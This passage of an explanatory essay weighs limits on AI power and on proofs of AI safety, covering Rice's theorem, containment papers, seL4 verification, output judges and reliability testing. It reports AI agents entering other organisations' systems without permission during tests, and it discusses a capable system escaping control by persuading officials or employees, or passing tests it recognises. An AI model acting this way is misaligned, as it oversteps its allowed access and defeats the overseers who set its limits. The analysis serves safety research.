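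The result also doesn't apply directly to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might use the models for other things, such as planning. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and no published trial of this kind has used 2026 models. If newer models still fail to help novices, the reason will probably have more to do with practical skill than with any theorem about computation.

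### Limits that get in an attacker's way

Some limits do make harm more difficult. The table lists four of them, with the ways around each.

| Limit | What it prevents | Can an attacker go around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound encryption | Reading a message or forging a signature without the key | Often, by stealing the key or deceiving someone who has it |
| Long-range unpredictability | Relying on particular events far in the future | Often, by working in short steps and adjusting the plan |
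| Physical trial and error | Getting results that only experiments can provide without doing the experiments | Only partly, by hiring skilled people or doing several experiments at once |
| The cost of computing | Running huge numbers of copies or making endless attempts | Partly, by choosing fewer targets or using other people's computers |

Encryption stops an attacker who has only the scrambled messages to work with. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that an intelligence agency would never bother to break the encryption on someone's phone, but would replace the phone with a piece of uranium in the same shape.

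Unpredictability hardly affects a thief who can empty an account within an hour. It is a bigger obstacle to a plan for controlling a country over decades, because opponents adapt and small events can change which options are available. Unpredictability also hinders defenders, who can't foresee an attacker's next move.

Faster thinking can't fully remove the delays of physical trial and error. If each experiment takes two weeks and its design depends on the last result, 20 rounds take 40 weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero's few hours of chess practice with the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so it attributes the delay to how much data machines need, which future systems may reduce. Both arguments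 have some force. A better learner might need five rounds of experiments instead of 20, but those would still take ten weeks.

Cost matters most for plans that need many copies of a model. By the figures in the previous section, the chips to run 1,000 separate copies of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $280 million and need 16 megawatts of power. A state could afford this, but a small gang could not, and the purchase would be hard to hide.

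The gang may not need 1,000 copies, though. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, an attempt at the simulated network with the full 100 million tokens would cost $1,000. At a success rate of 30%, each success would cost about $3,300 on average, as much as 20 hours of work by an expert who charges $165 an hour. At 60%, it would cost half as much. The assumed price could be too high or too low, but a fall in price or a rise in reliability weakens this limit either way.

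Defenders can build on any of these limits. For example, the machine mentioned earlier accepts only digitally signed commands. An attacker who can't forge the signature has to steal the key or persuade someone to sign, so defenders know which routes to guard.

### Capability and power

In a passage from their original essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should judge what AI will do to the world by its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than by its intelligence. A brilliant adviser has little power if nobody listens. The division calculation in Robodebt had a great deal of power because the government acted on the result.

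The safety argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* starts from the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise at deployment. If so, a long chain of steps separates a new capability from its effects, and society can intervene at many points along it. The paper adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them just by improving its own design.

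A review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for instance to assess criminals or insurance customers, found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution was a major reason, and it was sometimes justified. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

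Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI under control without first ensuring it shares human values. They would place many defences where attacks occur. For example, they recommend filters, secure browsers and staff training against fraudulent emails, because the same tool can write both honest and fraudulent ones.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and it disputes nearly every step of this argument. It says the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals hesitated over official prediction tools, many doctors began using ChatGPT (76%, according to one survey it cites). It also thinks that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that the companies face few obstacles to using their own models.

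Its most important reply is that a sufficiently capable system could overcome outside limits too, for instance by influencing officials to remove regulations. This applies best to permissions, budgets and laws, because they depend on decisions that people can be persuaded to change. It applies less well to physical limits, since persuasion can't shorten an experiment that takes two weeks. The more a limit depends on human judgment, the less reliable it is against a system that is very good at influencing people. No existing system has shown that it can change a country's laws to suit itself, but the forecasters' claim is about future systems.

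The two sides also disagree about how far performance can exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The forecasters accept that every field has a limit but see no reason why it should be at the human level. They argue that exceptional people keep breaking earlier records and that better methods raise performance further.

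### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The donation experiment favours the forecasters on this last point. AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers, which would be unlikely if trained people were already close to the ceiling for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people who give to a cause they have come to care about aren't clearly doing that. Testing the prediction directly would mean trying to persuade people to harm themselves, which would raise ethical problems.

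The cyber results also fit the forecasters' expectation of fast progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that abilities might advance quickly, and fast progress doesn't settle whether those abilities lead to disaster. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is some evidence that a model can have such abilities without causing great damage, but it is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview, and the stronger version went only to selected organisations. Epoch expects that if everyone had access to abilities like these, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

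Anthropic's restriction on access is a limit outside the system, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. It works only as long as the company maintains it and nobody steals the model or builds an equally capable one.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. This is a problem for the view that risks arise at deployment, since no customer was using the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could keep this view by counting a test as a kind of deployment if the model has tools and a connection to the outside world. But society would then have fewer opportunities to intervene before a risk appears, because many of the later steps, such as new products and laws, would come too late. Still, none of these break-ins gave an AI system lasting power over anything important, which fits the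 claim that many obstacles remain after a capable system escapes human control.

Robodebt shows that outside limits on a program can be unreliable even when the program cannot resist them. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and let the scheme continue. According to the inquiry's overview in Tasmanian Times, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because an average did not prove what someone had actually earned. The department corrected those cases and kept using the same method for everyone else. The tribunal's decisions at this level were not public, so other recipients couldn't learn from them.

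Two court cases led the government to stop in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch. People who rely on outside limits to make AI safe therefore have to ask who will enforce them and how quickly. Such a delay would matter even more with a system that can find ways around the limits in the meantime.

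## What the limits do to proofs of safety

People who don't want to depend on outside limits would like a guarantee before anyone switches a system on, ideally a proof that it will never do certain things. But the theorems that critics cite to show what AI can't do also apply to programs that check other programs, so they restrict what anyone can prove about an AI system's safety.

### Rice's theorem

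Suppose a dam opens its floodgates whenever its computer issues the command OPEN. The operators want a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether the program will ever issue this command. Such a checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P that only calculates, and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs P on this input and issues OPEN if P stops.
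3. Give the new program to the checker. It issues OPEN only if P stops, so the checker's answer reveals whether P stops.

No program can find this out for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it has such a property. The proof is much the same. The new program first runs P and, if P stops, behaves like some program that has the property. If P never stops, the new program never outputs anything. (If programs without output have the property, we use an example that lacks it instead.) The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which a checker can count.

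*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than people and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes part of this, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being moral or contained. The theorem covers only outputs, so applying it to every trait is risky. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up stored answers, could give the same outputs as a program that works them out. But issuing OPEN is an output, so the result about the floodgates still holds.

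### Why a guarantee is harder than an attack

Many worst-case theorems place few limits on what AI can achieve, because an inventor or attacker needs to succeed only in some cases. But a guarantee of safety is a claim about the worst case. If a dam's control program is guaranteed never to flood the valley but opens the floodgates for one input in a billion, the guarantee is false, and an attacker only has to find that input.

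Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but the operators of the dam need a guarantee about only one program, for every input. They can also accept a checker that is too strict, such as one that rejects every program whose code contains the command OPEN or any means of producing it. This checker always finishes and never passes a dangerous program, but it also rejects a harmless program that contains the line "if 1 = 2, issue OPEN". Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the controls let it run whenever there is no reason to predict harm.

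A checker can be too strict to be useful. One that rejects every program never approves an unsafe one, but it also rejects all the safe ones. Gödel's theorem also implies that any sound proof system will leave some safe programs without a proof of their safety. But engineers can often rewrite a program until they can prove what they need.

### Systems that change themselves

A proof about today's version of a system may not hold for tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June, treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The main theorem about such systems makes three assumptions:

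- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next change will alter its status as safe or unsafe. Whether a program keeps its status is itself a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

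The third assumption is odd, because a silent program never issues a forbidden command. It also leaves a gap in Gumbau Mezquita's inference that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if people know the current one is. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes all its answers except one. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is right.

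The conclusion does hold for some rules if we count programs that print nothing as safe. For example, suppose a program runs another program, P, and then prints "done", and a rule of self-modification replaces "done" with OPEN. The original is safe whether or not P stops, but its successor is safe only if P runs forever. Predicting the successor's safety for every P would therefore solve the halting problem.

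The first assumption fits real systems poorly. A system that edits its own code works from the code itself, so two programs that behave alike today may develop differently. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this conclusion depends on defining a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction. People are general in the ordinary sense, even though they can't modify themselves that way.

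Developers could check each new version before it runs, or permit only certain kinds of change. Gumbau Mezquita writes that the first option sacrifices speed and the second sacrifices some ability to improve. He also acknowledges that the theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead start with parts that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

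One proposal is to build AI systems that always stop. One pass through a neural network always ends because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations. If the input has *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and examine every output. This makes the question decidable, but the check is usually impractical. An input of 300 bits, or fewer than forty letters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

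The limit on the size of the input is essential. Without it, a program could accept any whole number *n*, run P for *n* steps, and issue OPEN if P has stopped by then. This program stops for every *n*, but it issues OPEN for some *n* if and only if P eventually stops. A checker that could always tell whether such a program is safe would again solve the halting problem.

Loops can remove the guarantee too. A language model generates text until it produces an end token, which might never happen, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit, such as a counter that ends the run. Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward that falls as the system keeps running. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system has learned to act on that reward.

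Gumbau Mezquita replies that a checker may be able to verify any one finite machine, but no algorithm can determine whether a safety property holds across all possible finite machines. That is true, but engineers need the guarantee only for the machines they build. A better objection is the amount of computation a check could require, and Melo and colleagues concede that a decidable question may still be intractable.

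They also point out that a machine that always stops can be thoroughly misaligned, meaning it does not do what people intended. Robodebt was misaligned in this sense, even though its division of annual incomes always stopped.

### Blocking a command instead of predicting it

The operators of the dam don't need to predict whether a program will issue OPEN, because they can put a second program between the computer and the floodgates to block the command whenever it appears. Melo and colleagues describe a general version, in which a "judge" examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the judge checks one actual output at a time rather than everything the program might do.

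The operators then have to trust the program that does the blocking. That program can be small, and engineers have proved strong claims about small programs, such as the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls how other programs use memory and devices. According to the seL4 project, computer-checked proofs establish that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C code, and that applications cannot read or change one another's data without permission.

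seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. Among other things, the proofs assume that:

- the hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it
- about 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct
- about 1,200 lines of code have started the kernel properly
- devices that can write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel.

The proof about secrecy also leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes. No proof about the code can prevent a cosmic ray from changing a bit in memory.

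The project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the first proof in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the developers' own account, but they also cite outside researchers who tested CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code. The researchers used about six years of processor time on it, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a wrong translation.

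Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that verification can help with superintelligence, because they expect such machines to use programming languages that can express any program and to take in the state of the whole world. The first reason is weak, since C is also such a language and the seL4 team still wrote a kernel in it that they could verify. The second is stronger, because nobody has a precise description of the world against which to check a program's effects.

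A verified kernel such as seL4 could restrict an AI system even if nobody understood how the system worked. If the kernel denies the system network access, the proof holds whatever the system computes, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. But the kernel cannot stop the system from persuading an employee to send a message for it. No one has proved anything comparable about the general behaviour of a large language model. Programmers wrote seL4 to be verified, whereas training sets a model's billions of numbers without regard to whether anyone can check them.

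### Saying what "harmless" means

Some dangers are easy to describe precisely. Fox mentions a trading program that lost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes, about $10 million a minute. A simple program can enforce a rule that trading must stop after a loss of $10 million, if the firm can measure its losses as they occur.

"Harmless" is much harder to define, because harm depends on what happens after the program produces an output. The same dose of a drug can cure one patient and kill another. A city might require that its ambulance dispatch program never cause a death, but if two people need the only ambulance, one of them may die whatever the program does. The city could instead require that the program never make deaths more likely, but then whoever judges the program would have to know what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that, and estimating it can be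 as hard as forecasting.

The research group Trustworthy Systems warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Australian officials could have commissioned a proof that Robodebt's program correctly divided every income by the number of fortnights. The proof would have been valid, and the student who owed nothing would still have received a bill for more than $2,000.

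Fox distinguishes between deciding what people want from intelligent machines and ensuring that the machines do it. Between these two steps, people must state their wishes precisely enough for a machine. One proposal is to let machines learn those wishes instead of having programmers write them down. Developers already train filters that detect and block harmful answers from language models. But like any fitted model, such a filter can make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and Melo and colleagues accept that it provides no formal guarantee. A proof that the system blocks every answer the filter classifies as harmful would not cover harmful answers that the filter misclassifies.

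### What tests can establish

People rely on plenty of software without any proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. In simple cases, we can calculate how much confidence tests provide.

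Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is

$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass all 3,000 trials at most about 5% of the time. If a system does pass them all, the result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed for this confidence is about 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

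| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Failures at that rate with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

One failure during the tests raises the first requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. If a person needs a minute to judge each result, judging 3 million trials takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Programs can judge results faster, but then their mistakes affect the estimate.

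Trials aren't independent when they resemble one another too closely. If a tester takes 30 questions and words each in 100 ways, the system may pass or fail all 100 versions of a question together. In the extreme case, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and passing them all supports only a failure rate below about 10%. The same problem affects safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 harmful output in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million. If developers trained both filters on the same data and the filters share the same blind spots, the pair may still miss 1 in 1,000.

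The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, and the system must not change afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions of a program, each of which passes every test so far and fails on the next input. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident, but it can happen on purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fraud.

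Attackers cause a similar problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, 3 million random trials have about a 0.3% chance of including such an input. An attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it with others.
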